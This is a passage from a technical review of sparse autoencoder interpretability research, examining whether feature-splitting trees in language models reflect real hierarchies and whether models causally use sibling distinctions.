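b₂ = (1, 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71)
b₃ = (1, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, 0.71)
b₄ = (1, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71)

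If an SAE has only four latents for instruments, one run might learn the directions of the four a's and another those of the four b's. The two solutions have exactly the same loss, because swapping the a's with the b's doesn't change the lengths of the eight vectors or the angles between them.

The best match for a₁ among the b's has a cosine similarity of 0.67. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the two runs share no latents. But the a's and the b's have the same sum, (4, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41, 1.41), and span the same four-dimensional space. The best single latent for all eight instruments points along that sum, so a narrower SAE would learn the same parent in either run, even though the children differ.

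With eight latents, both runs could learn one for every instrument and so end up with the same set. A continuous quantity, such as the day of the year, has no complete list of values to cover, so different runs could keep placing their latents at different points on the same circle.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this pattern in GPT-2. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each, changing only the random start, and measured how often each latent reappeared. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most did so either in nearly every run or in almost none.

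The unstable latents fired less often, and their explanations mentioned word fragments more often. Removing them did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. An individual unstable branch of a tree may therefore matter less than a stable one.

The unstable latents didn't recur, but their directions lay in a similar region of the space in every run. The dimensions that best summarised these directions in one SAE also summarised them well in the others. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often divide the same region in different ways, and they reproduced the effect with artificial data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) similarly reports that SAEs trained from different starting points gave nearly identical results when used to study a model's representations as a whole.

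That does not yet show that a particular family has a stable parent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled all the unstable latents, and their directions effectively filled about 60% of the available dimensions. A region that large could hold many families, and even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. Showing that one small family stays within its own subspace would therefore be much stronger evidence.

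### The missing comparison of trees

None of these studies compares splitting trees between random starts, or between trained and randomised models. Such a comparison would require training SAEs at several widths on a trained model, on the same model before training, and on randomised versions with and without the trained embeddings. Each width would need several random starts, and the SAE corpus and sparsity would have to stay the same throughout.

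Individual latents often fail to match, so the comparison shouldn't depend on them. One option is to record the SAE width at which two pieces of text stop activating the same latent. "Violin" and "cello" might separate only in the widest SAE, while "violin" and "drum" separate at a much smaller width. If many such pairs separated in the same order in every run, the tree would be reproducible even if its latents weren't. Researchers could also test whether the latents below each parent span more similar subspaces across runs than randomly chosen groups of the same size do.

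If the order also appeared in the fully randomised model, the text, the architecture and the SAE would be enough to explain it. If it appeared only when the embeddings kept their trained values, it would come from what the model had learned about individual tokens. If it appeared only in the fully trained model, it would depend on the learned layers. Repeating the experiment on models trained on different text would then help show how far the order reflects the pretraining data.

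## Do autoencoders designed to learn trees recover the model's hierarchy?

Several groups have designed SAEs that record which latents belong together, or at least keep a general latent alongside its narrower ones. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the boldest reason for designing SAEs this way. They call feature splitting "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model", and their method uses splitting to build a tree.

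Feature splitting alone can't support the claim that the model has a hierarchy, since features for independent colours and shapes split too. But a tree-building method could supply better evidence if it found a tree in hierarchical data but not in other data.

### Learning the links during training

Luo and colleagues train four SAEs at once, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, on the same activations. A latent can have one parent, in the next smaller SAE. Training combines four steps:

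1. Each SAE reconstructs the activation separately, with the usual penalties for error and for the number of active latents.
2. For each parent, the method compares the parent's contribution to the reconstruction (its activation times its direction) with the sum of its children's contributions. It adds the squared difference to the loss, with a weight of 0.01.
3. About 5% of the time, at random, the children's summed contribution replaces the parent's in the smaller SAE's reconstruction.
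4. Every 5,000 training steps, the method reassigns each latent to the parent with the most similar encoder vector. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

In the earlier dog example, suppose the dog latent contributes p and the labrador latent in the next SAE contributes p + q. The difference, q, has length one, so step 2 adds 0.01 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by making the two latents more alike. The links therefore influence the latents, which then determine the next set of links.

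For comparison, the researchers trained four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule. These are the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 50 latents active in each SAE:

| Measure | Learned together | Linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, largest SAE | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| First-letter absorption score, largest SAE | 0.078 | 0.156 |
| How often the parent fires when its child does | 77% | 66% |
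| How often the child fires when its parent does | 43% | 34% |
| Errors when predicting parents from children | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The last row gives the number of parents that violate the rule that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. A language model also judged 5,000 pairs, and it recognised a parent–child relation more often when the SAEs had learned the links together. In one tree, a latent for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines, which has one child for the words "science" and "scientists" and another for names such as "biology" and "physics".

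Learning the links during training gives a tidier tree than adding them later. But steps 2 and 3 train parents and children to agree, and the last three rows of the table measure that agreement. In one variant, Luo and colleagues fixed the tree early in training and let only the latents keep changing. This variant had 24.2 errors, achieving about 80% of the improvement without any later search for better links. Latents can evidently adapt to the links they are given. The early links were based on similarity, so a test with random links is still needed.

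Two other findings have similar problems. Limiting parents to two children raised the errors to 22.8, which the researchers take as a sign that concepts in language models naturally have more than two branches. But a looser limit lets more latents keep their most similar parent, which should lower the errors on almost any data. The researchers also found that activations that trigger sibling latents lie close together, and concluded that the hierarchy is inherent in the model's geometry. But the method made those latents siblings because their encoder vectors resembled the same parent's.

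The absorption result is more informative, because the loss doesn't refer to first letters and Gemma demonstrably represents them. Absorption fell by half, which suggests that the general latents match this property of the model better. On Qwen3-4B, however, parents fired only 35% of the time when their children did, compared with 31% when the links were added afterwards. Luo and colleagues leave open whether such mismatches come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

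### Nested reconstructions

In that method, a child is a more specific version of its parent and belongs to a separate SAE. The other designs put both in one SAE, where the child can add what the parent leaves out.

The Matryoshka SAE's loss is designed to produce a hierarchy of latents. In the main experiment of *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE reconstructed each activation five times, using only the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Training minimised the sum of the five errors.

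Suppose the "dog" latent is in the first group and the "labrador" latent is in a later one. If the dog latent doesn't fire on "labrador", the first reconstruction misses both p and q, a squared error of 2. If it does fire, the error is only 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error. With one short reconstruction and one full one, absorption reduces the total sparsity penalty by only 1.59λ, or 0.16 when λ is 0.1, so keeping the dog latent active is better. This protection doesn't apply if both latents are in the same group, because every reconstruction then includes both or neither.

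On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 latents active, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent for each first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%), which the researchers expected because the nested losses discourage splits that would save active latents.

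They found the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words still fired on the name.

These results show that a general latent can survive in a wide SAE, so splitting it isn't inevitable. They don't show that the order of the latents matches levels in the model. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the early latents as capturing "broad, high-frequency features". But a narrow feature could also appear among the early latents if it is very common in the SAE corpus. Martin-Linares and Ling add that Matryoshka training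 doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will recur in another run or at another sparsity level.

### Better reconstruction as evidence

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the tree into the SAE. Each ordinary latent is a parent with its own small SAE of 16 or 64 sub-latents. The small SAE runs only when its parent is active, and only one of its sub-latents can contribute at a time. The reconstruction is the sum of the contributions from the active parents and their chosen sub-latents. The loss also includes the error from the parents alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that the parents must be useful without their sub-latents.

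The design follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this paper. Its sub-latents represent what a child concept adds to its parent. Muchane and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than standard SAEs did, and one version matched a standard SAE that took four times as much computation to run.

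That result can be evidence of a real hierarchy because the sub-latents are so constrained. A sub-latent can't fire without its parent or alongside a sibling, and it works in only four or eight of the model's 2,304 dimensions. The sub-latents should help little if the activations aren't arranged in roughly this way. They also didn't reduce interpretability on the measures the researchers used. First-letter absorption fell, and translations of the same sentence activated more of the same latents. On average, an English sentence and its French translation shared about 3.8 of their eight most active latents, compared with 3.1 for the standard SAE.

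However, the comparison doesn't appear to have used equal sparsity. The new design uses 32 parent latents at a time and can add one sub-latent for each, so up to 64 latents can be active. A standard SAE would also reconstruct better with 64 active latents than with 32. A fairer test would allow both SAEs the same number of active latents and include a version whose sub-latents could fire with any parent. If sub-latents tied to one parent did as well as unrestricted ones, that would be good evidence that the model's finer distinctions depend on the broader ones.

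Even at equal sparsity, the improvement could come from sub-latents tiling a continuous quantity. If the activations for one parent formed a ring around its direction, sixteen evenly spaced sub-latents would remove almost 99% of the error left by the parent.

Muchane and colleagues judged the hierarchy itself from examples. A latent for marriage has sub-latents for divorce and engagement, and one for airports has sub-latents for US airports, airport size and the word "airport". They also tried the architecture on Gemma's unembedding vectors. With whitening, it found sensible groups, such as US states with a sub-latent for Midwestern ones, but without it the latents had no coherent meaning. The architecture therefore doesn't produce a readable tree from every input. But the parent latents lost their meaning along with their sub-latents, so this comparison gives little evidence about the links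 between them.

### Testing the links

If an SAE's design lets a child latent fire only when its parent does, their firing together is no evidence that they are related. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that firing together is weak evidence in other SAEs too. One latent with no clear meaning fired on 20% of tokens, so it looked like the parent of many unrelated latents. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those political words looked like its child.

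Cao and colleagues add a test of direction. They train a probe to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and use the probe's direction to represent the child's concept. The decoder directions of both parent and child must point partly along it. The time latent passes this test with a latent for weekdays but fails it with the political one. They still require the latents to fire together, because direction alone also leads to mistakes. For example, a latent for "Mon" and "Poly" as prefixes matched the direction for "Monday" slightly better than the time latent did.

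Their Tree SAE combines the two requirements. Its latents are arranged in several layers. Each latent can have a parent in any earlier layer, and fires only if that parent does. The SAE's loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using successively more layers, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method moves latents that have stopped firing to parents with a large total reconstruction loss. It aims to allocate children in proportion to these totals. For example, if three parents have totals of 60, 30 and 10, it aims to give them six, three and one of ten available children.

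A parent's total is its average loss multiplied by how often it fires. This is close to the p × V formula for the gain from splitting a group, and it depends on the SAE corpus in the same way. A parent that fires often will tend to get more children even if the model makes no finer distinctions within its category. The number of branches in a Tree SAE is therefore poor evidence of how many subcategories the model has.

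Cao and colleagues compared SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. They sampled 100 parents from each SAE and checked the suggested children. More pairs passed both tests in the Tree SAE than in the Matryoshka, matching-pursuit or standard SAEs. The Tree SAE's absorption was about as low as that of Matryoshka SAEs, and its reconstruction was better. But part of this advantage follows from the design, as with Luo and colleagues' method. The Tree SAE directly enforces one of the requirements, and Cao and colleagues prove that its loss favours the other in a simplified case with one parent and one child.

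The tests also can't distinguish a hierarchy from a grid, such as the earlier one of coloured shapes. Suppose an SAE has a parent for "blue" and a child that points along "square" but fires only on blue squares. A probe for blue squares would point roughly halfway between the two directions, so the pair could pass both tests. A pair with "square" as the parent could pass them too. The tests are useful for rejecting unrelated pairs, but passing them doesn't show that one concept is broader in the model.

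### Recovering a known hierarchy

Artificial data can show whether a method finds a known hierarchy. The Matryoshka researchers built a tree of features in 20 dimensions, in which a child feature could be present only if its parent was. A standard SAE absorbed parent features into the latents for their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered every feature almost exactly. But the experiment used two numbers that nobody knows for a language model. Both SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features, and training steered the Matryoshka SAE towards the true average number of active features.

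*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test, with 11 general concepts, three of which had three children each, and varied how similar the concepts on each level were. Standard SAEs again absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but made siblings point partly in opposite directions, which they didn't do in the data.

The Matryoshka loss may explain this. Take the three breeds from the earlier example, p + q₁, p + q₂ and p + q₃. If they are equally common and dogs appear only as one of them, the single latent that best reconstructs all three has direction p + m, where m is the average of the three q's. The children then represent q₁ − m, q₂ − m and q₃ − m. Any two of these have a cosine similarity of −0.5, although q₁, q₂ and q₃ are perpendicular to one another. The SAE would correctly have a parent and three children, but none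 of their four directions would match the model's.

Costa and colleagues propose a different encoder, based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm. It finds the latent direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains. In their test, it recovered both the levels and the similarities within them, unless concepts on the same level were very similar. In several vision models, it also reconstructed activations more accurately than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. The researchers caution that the method may be poorly suited to data without a hierarchy.

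Matching pursuit doesn't by itself keep a parent active. Suppose "labrador" is 2p + q. If the SAE has a dog latent along p and a latent for the labrador difference along q, the encoder picks the dog latent first, with a match of 2, and then the other. But a latent for the whole labrador would match at √5, or about 2.24, so the encoder would pick it first and leave nothing for the dog latent. This may be why Cao and colleagues found more absorption in matching-pursuit SAEs than in standard ones on GPT-2 Small. The same SAEs had the best reconstruction of any they tested, whereas the Matryoshka SAE on Gemma had less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction than its baseline. Better reconstruction therefore isn't a reliable sign that an SAE has kept the general concepts.

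### Controls for an imposed tree

The two tests on artificial data are the main controls in these five papers:

| Method | Comparison on a trained model | Test with a known hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Six other SAE designs | Yes |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Standard SAEs | Yes, with some childless concepts |
| Muchane and colleagues | Standard SAEs | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Separate SAEs, linked afterwards | No |
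| Tree SAE | Standard, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs | No |

None of the papers' main experiments uses data with no hierarchy, randomly shuffled links or a randomised language model. A method that recovers a known hierarchy can find a tree, but it might also produce one where none exists. The eight childless concepts in Costa and colleagues' data are a partial check, since they had no lower level to find.

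Each missing control would rule out something different. Shuffling the links at the start and keeping them fixed would show how much agreement the autoencoder's training can create between arbitrary parents and children. A randomised model would show how much of the tree appears without the language model's training, provided that the judge assessed the links and not just the latents. Flat data such as coloured shapes would also help, because neither colour nor shape belongs above the other, and a method that imposes a tree could put either on top. If "blue" is the parent of "square" in one run and its child in the next, the levels come from the method.

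## Does the model use the distinctions that splitting reveals?

A tree could pass all those controls and still contain distinctions that the model doesn't use. Suppose one latent fires on violins and its sibling fires on drums. The model uses this distinction if replacing one latent with the other, while holding their shared content fixed, changes its later computation or output in the way we would expect from the distinction. At the word "violin", for example, replacing the violin latent with the drum latent should make "bow" less likely and "sticks" more likely, but barely affect words that suit any instrument, such as "played".

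### Testing a distinction between siblings

Let g be a direction of length one for the content that all instruments share. If the violin latent's direction d₁ extends a distance a₁ along g, and the drum latent's direction d₂ extends a₂, the edited activation vector is

x′ = x − f·d₁ + (a₁/a₂)·f·d₂

where f is the violin latent's activation. The factor a₁/a₂ keeps the amount of g the same. If a₁ were 0.71 and a₂ were 0.89, a swap without this factor would raise the shared instrument content by about a quarter, and any change in the output might come from that.

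The test then has six steps:

1. Before looking at any output, list the words that the swap should make more likely, those it should make less likely, and those it shouldn't affect.
2. Run texts that mention violins through the model up to the SAE's layer, and record x and f.
3. Estimate g from other texts, for example by using the broad instrument latent of a narrower SAE.
4. Replace x with x′, leaving everything else in x as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
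5. Run the remaining layers and measure the change for each group of words.
6. Repeat with the opposite swap and with the controls.

One control is to push x the same distance in a random direction, because any large enough push can disturb a model. This control is fairly weak, since most random directions miss whatever the later layers respond to. A stricter control swaps two latents from an unrelated family, or changes randomly chosen latents. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why the stricter control matters, although it studied a recurrent puzzle-solving network rather than a language model. Switching off the SAE latents that fired most strongly damaged the network's answers, but switching off the same number of random latents did about as much damage.

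The edited vector should also be one that the model could have produced from real text. Otherwise the test shows how the model reacts to a vector that would never occur in normal use. Researchers can make the edit more realistic by copying the relevant component from real sentences about drums, but a single violin-to-drum vector probably won't suit every sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with the same words in prompts about attributes such as their category or associated feelings. Changing the prompt moved each word's activation differently. Across the models tested, the most important single direction accounted for only about 7% to 15% of the variation in these movements.

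All this work is necessary because a latent can track something perfectly and still have no effect. For a small edit Δ, the change in an output F is approximately

Δ · ∇F(x)

where the gradient ∇F(x) records how quickly F changes as x moves in each direction. If the edit is perpendicular to the gradient, a small edit does almost nothing. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) uses this formula to show that the latents most strongly associated with an answer needn't be the ones with the largest effect on it. For larger edits, the gradient can also change along the way. Effects can differ between contexts too, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which steering a model had the opposite of the intended effect. Results for separate sentences are therefore more informative than a single average.

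### Ablation and pinning

Bricken and colleagues intervened on individual latents in their one-layer model, though they didn't run this sibling test. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Its logit weights favour Arabic characters, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these weights might exaggerate its importance, since its activations could be too small to matter, or it could fire only where other latents had already made Arabic characters very unlikely.

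They therefore ablated the latent, setting it to zero throughout a passage and running the rest of the model. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, especially where the latent had been more active. In their examples, the only predictions that improved were for punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also tried the reverse, pinning the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued a text that began with the numbers from 1 to 10. They report that text generated by pinning a latent matches their interpretation of it.

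These examples are hand-picked, but a broader check gave a similar result. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of when it fired, then used the explanation to judge which tokens the latent made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents, compared with 58% for the model's neurons and 50% by chance.

Bricken and colleagues argue that this agreement must come from the model, because SAE training ignores what the later weights do with the activations. The argument is sound and makes it very unlikely that such latents merely reflect patterns in the SAE corpus. It doesn't establish that a latent's direction is exactly right, because a direction that only partly overlaps with the one the model uses will have part of the same effect.

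Marks, Rager and colleagues extended this kind of evidence beyond the one-layer model in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used interpretable latents to build small networks that causally contribute to a language model's behaviour.

The one-layer model's logit weights also give some evidence about sibling latents, because they show roughly how swapping one for another would change the model's predictions. Replacing the base64 letter latent with the digit latent would lower the scores of digits, as expected from the tokenizer's rules. Similarly, one latent in the Hebrew family fires on Hebrew text in general, while another fires on the first part of a character that the tokenizer has split and promotes the bytes that can complete it.

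Comparing siblings' logit weights across the whole vocabulary can mislead, however. Bricken and colleagues matched two latents from separately trained models that both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for a scientific journal. Their activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and their weights differed on words that were already implausible. Two siblings' logit weights could differ in the same way even if the model doesn't use the difference.

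None of this tests the links between latents at different widths, so every latent in a splitting tree could pass an ablation test even if the tree were wrong. Ablating a latent along p + q removes the parent's content and the child's together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Suppose a model represents colours and shapes independently, as in the earlier example, and an SAE has a "blue square" latent. Ablating that latent would hurt predictions about blue things and about squares, so it would look useful. A "blue" latent in a narrower SAE would look useful too, even though the model doesn't treat squares as a kind of blue thing.

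### Autoencoders trained on the model's output

If the model doesn't use some of the distinctions in its activations, an SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions should be less likely to encode them. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-2 Small. The work was partly a response to Marks and colleagues' finding that, for some behaviours, much of the causal effect ran through the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

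Braun and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's output and ran the rest of the model. They trained the SAE to keep the resulting next-token probabilities close to the original ones. This leaves open the possibility that the SAE reaches the right predictions by an unusual route through the later layers. They therefore trained a second kind of SAE that also had to keep the activations in the later layers close to the originals. All their SAEs had a sparsity penalty and started with 46,080 latents. These are the three they compared most closely:

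| What the SAE had to preserve | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed roughly twice as many active latents to preserve the model's predictions about as well, so much of what it encoded must have contributed little to those predictions.

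Braun and colleagues estimated how much splitting had occurred by measuring the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its nearest neighbour in the same SAE. On average, this similarity was 0.166 higher in the ordinary SAE than in the one trained only on output (95% confidence interval 0.163 to 0.168), but only 0.04 higher than in the SAE that also preserved later activations (0.037 to 0.043). They took this as a sign that the ordinary SAE had split more features, some of them in ways that don't matter for the output.

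The smaller gap is more trustworthy, because SAEs trained only on output learned quite different latents when the researchers changed the random seed. These SAEs also disturbed the later activations much more. Evidently many sets of latents can produce similar predictions, so the directions in any one of these SAEs are weak evidence of what the model uses.

Orthogonality is also a poor measure of splitting. In the earlier dog example, three whole-breed latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each other, while the latents for "dog" and for each breed's difference from it are all perpendicular. Both sets distinguish the same breeds, so an SAE could become more orthogonal without losing any distinctions if it stored the parent separately.

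Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy, and one of their results counts against it. Within each type of SAE, those with fewer live latents tended to have more similar neighbours, although less splitting should have made neighbours less similar. They suggest that similarity may depend more on sparsity or on how well the SAE preserves the output. The three SAEs in the table differ considerably in sparsity, which could explain part of the gap.

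In their examples, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by". The corresponding latents in the SAE that preserved output and later activations fired on "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. Latents for "at" showed a similar pattern. But the SAE trained to preserve output sometimes had more latents for a subject than the ordinary SAE did. It had 48 latents in a region of the map that mostly contained latents for the markers between documents, while the ordinary SAE had two there.

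A broad "by" latent also doesn't prove that the model ignores the difference between "led by" and "killed by", because other latents active at the same token could carry information about the verb. Swapping the ordinary SAE's two latents would test directly whether the model uses the distinction.

In a later layer, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only two from the other SAE. The 593 had no obvious theme in common, but they all pointed away from a direction in which GPT-2's activations are extremely large at the first token of a text. The researchers describe this direction as functionally unimportant. Similar latents can therefore cluster because of a property of the activations that has little effect on the output and nothing to do with a hierarchy of meanings.

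### Swapping one parent for another

Sakata and colleagues intervened on parents directly, using the directions they had estimated for categories instead of SAE latents. Given a prompt such as "Paris is part of", they changed the activation at "Paris" in every layer:

h′ = h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

Here v_Germany and v_France are the directions for things that belong to each country, ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, and β sets the strength of the edit. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B with three ways of estimating the directions:

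| Subject | Linear maps | Linear classifier | Average of the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| People | 65% | 32% | 10% |
| Organisations | 57% | 35% | 7% |
| Organisms | 57% | 28% | 18% |
| Research topics | 35% | 20% | 5% |

In one success, the model placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. In another, it identified Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player. But when the researchers tried to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player, it still identified him as a basketball player.

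These experiments provide good evidence that the models use information about parents when a prompt requires it. The averages did particularly badly. This matters for splitting trees because a broad SAE latent often points roughly along the average of the cases it covers, so it could identify a category and still be a poor way to change what the model does with that category.

Sakata and colleagues calculated the linear maps from the gradients of the model's computation as it went from child to parent, so the maps favour directions that influence later activations. SAE latents lack this advantage. The maps' success is therefore less surprising than the agreement Bricken and colleagues found between when a latent fires and what it does.

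Information about a parent was also often present where the interventions failed. On organism examples that all four models had answered correctly, the researchers could identify the parent in Qwen3 14B 80% of the time but change the model's answer only 12% of the time. They suggest that the representations affecting this model's answers may not be linear. Maps fitted on one subject also often identified parents in another, but interventions with those maps succeeded much less often, and sometimes almost never.

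The success rates measure only whether the answer changes, not whether the rest of the hierarchy stays intact. After the edit, the model should still place "Paris" in Europe, and a random edit of the same size shouldn't turn France into Germany. The main comparisons test other ways of estimating the parents, not these two predictions.

### A family that the model uses as a whole

Gurnee and colleagues' study of counting comes closer to the full test. In it, ten latents each cover a range of character counts. The researchers removed the dimensions that hold the count and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

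When they swapped one count for another, the model broke the line in a different place. The swap still worked when they confined it to the six dimensions that contain the curve. This left most of the activation unchanged, and the replacement values were averages from real activations.

The next step in the computation uses the curve as a whole. To tell whether a line is nearly full, the model compares the current count with the usual line width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a model that compare positions in the text, that rotate one curve until it lines up with the other. In a simplified version with two dimensions, let count i lie at angle iθ on a circle and width k at angle kθ. A head that rotates the counts by mθ then calculates

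cos((k − i − m)θ)

The head's attention score is largest when the line width exceeds the character count by a fixed offset, whatever the count is. One rotation moves the whole curve of counts, so the head doesn't need a separate rule for each range. Several heads use different offsets because one head alone couldn't distinguish some distances, such as 5 and 17 characters from the end of the line.

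Researchers could describe the same computation as many interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues consider this description accurate but needlessly complicated, and call the extra complexity a "complexity tax". In this family, the curve is a better candidate than any single latent on it for the unit the model uses.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed the development of a similar curve in a small model trained to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect. As the curve formed, removing them damaged the model's predictions more and more, so the model came to use the structure as it developed.

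Descriptions of single latents can hide a shared role like this. T-Tech's follow-up on open models, *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, reports that SAE latents recover the detailed position structure, but that automatically generated labels often miss the latents' role in counting. A family named from those labels might look like a loose collection of topics even though its latents work together.

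### Grouping latents in circuits

Researchers who trace a model's computation often regroup related latents. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what those blocks compute. It then builds an attribution graph of how the latents influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt.

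These graphs can contain many latents with similar roles, so researchers sort them by hand into groups called supernodes. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Chicago, for example, they might group several latents connected with Illinois and treat them as one step. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* presents a way to automate this by giving a language model descriptions of the latents. This method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals.

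Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from a public site for exploring latents, describes a tool for changing all the latents in such a group together. If boosting an Illinois group makes "Springfield" more likely, that is evidence that its members have the role they were grouped for. Because they all change at once, this test can't show whether the model uses the differences between them. The groups also may not match branches of a splitting tree, because researchers choose latents for their role in one prompt, and two latents can share that role without being close in direction or having a common parent.

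### Changing parents and children separately

A few studies have tried to separate general content from specific content. Chanin and colleagues did this in their spelling experiment by removing the general S direction from the "short" latent before switching the latent off. Researchers could use the same method to test more familiar parent features, such as "animal" or "dog".

*HiPACE* (2026) tested parent and child directions from the same families. Adding either direction raised the correct parent category's score, relative to the alternatives, by a median of 0.0523, which increases the category's odds by about 5%. Reversing the parent direction lowered the score by 0.0474. Controls with random directions ruled out a general effect of disturbing the model.

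The equal effects of parent and child show that both directions contain something that promotes the parent category, but they don't separate the effects of the two levels. A whole-labrador latent, for example, contains the dog direction and so should also promote "dog". The study recommends a finer test in which researchers first remove the parent's direction from the child's. Adding the dog direction should then make dog words more likely without favouring any breed, while adding the rest of the labrador direction should favour labradors over poodles without making dogs more likely in general. Removing the parent direction lowered the category's score by only 0.0086, so the model may also have other sources for this information.

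Families can also spread one concept over several latents, which makes each latent look less important than the concept is. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an SAE whose latents can have several parents. For 20 of 26 concepts, researchers had to change the two leading latents of a standard SAE together to exceed the effect of one latent in the multi-parent SAE. Ablating a single child in a standard SAE may therefore fail to reveal a distinction that the model uses.

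Cleanly separating the parent from the child wouldn't prove that one belongs under the other. Changing "square" to "circle" while keeping "blue" fixed would pass the sibling test, because the model can use shape without treating it as a subdivision of colour. A real child increment should matter mainly when its parent is present, so a further test is to make the same change to red shapes. If it works equally well there, the distinction doesn't depend on "blue".

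The causal evidence is therefore strongest for individual latents and for the content that some families of latents share. There is also evidence that models use some distinctions between sibling latents, such as digits versus letters in base64 or different positions in a line, but not that they use the distinctions from splitting in general. No experiment described here shows that a model treats the latents at two levels of a splitting tree as a category and its members.
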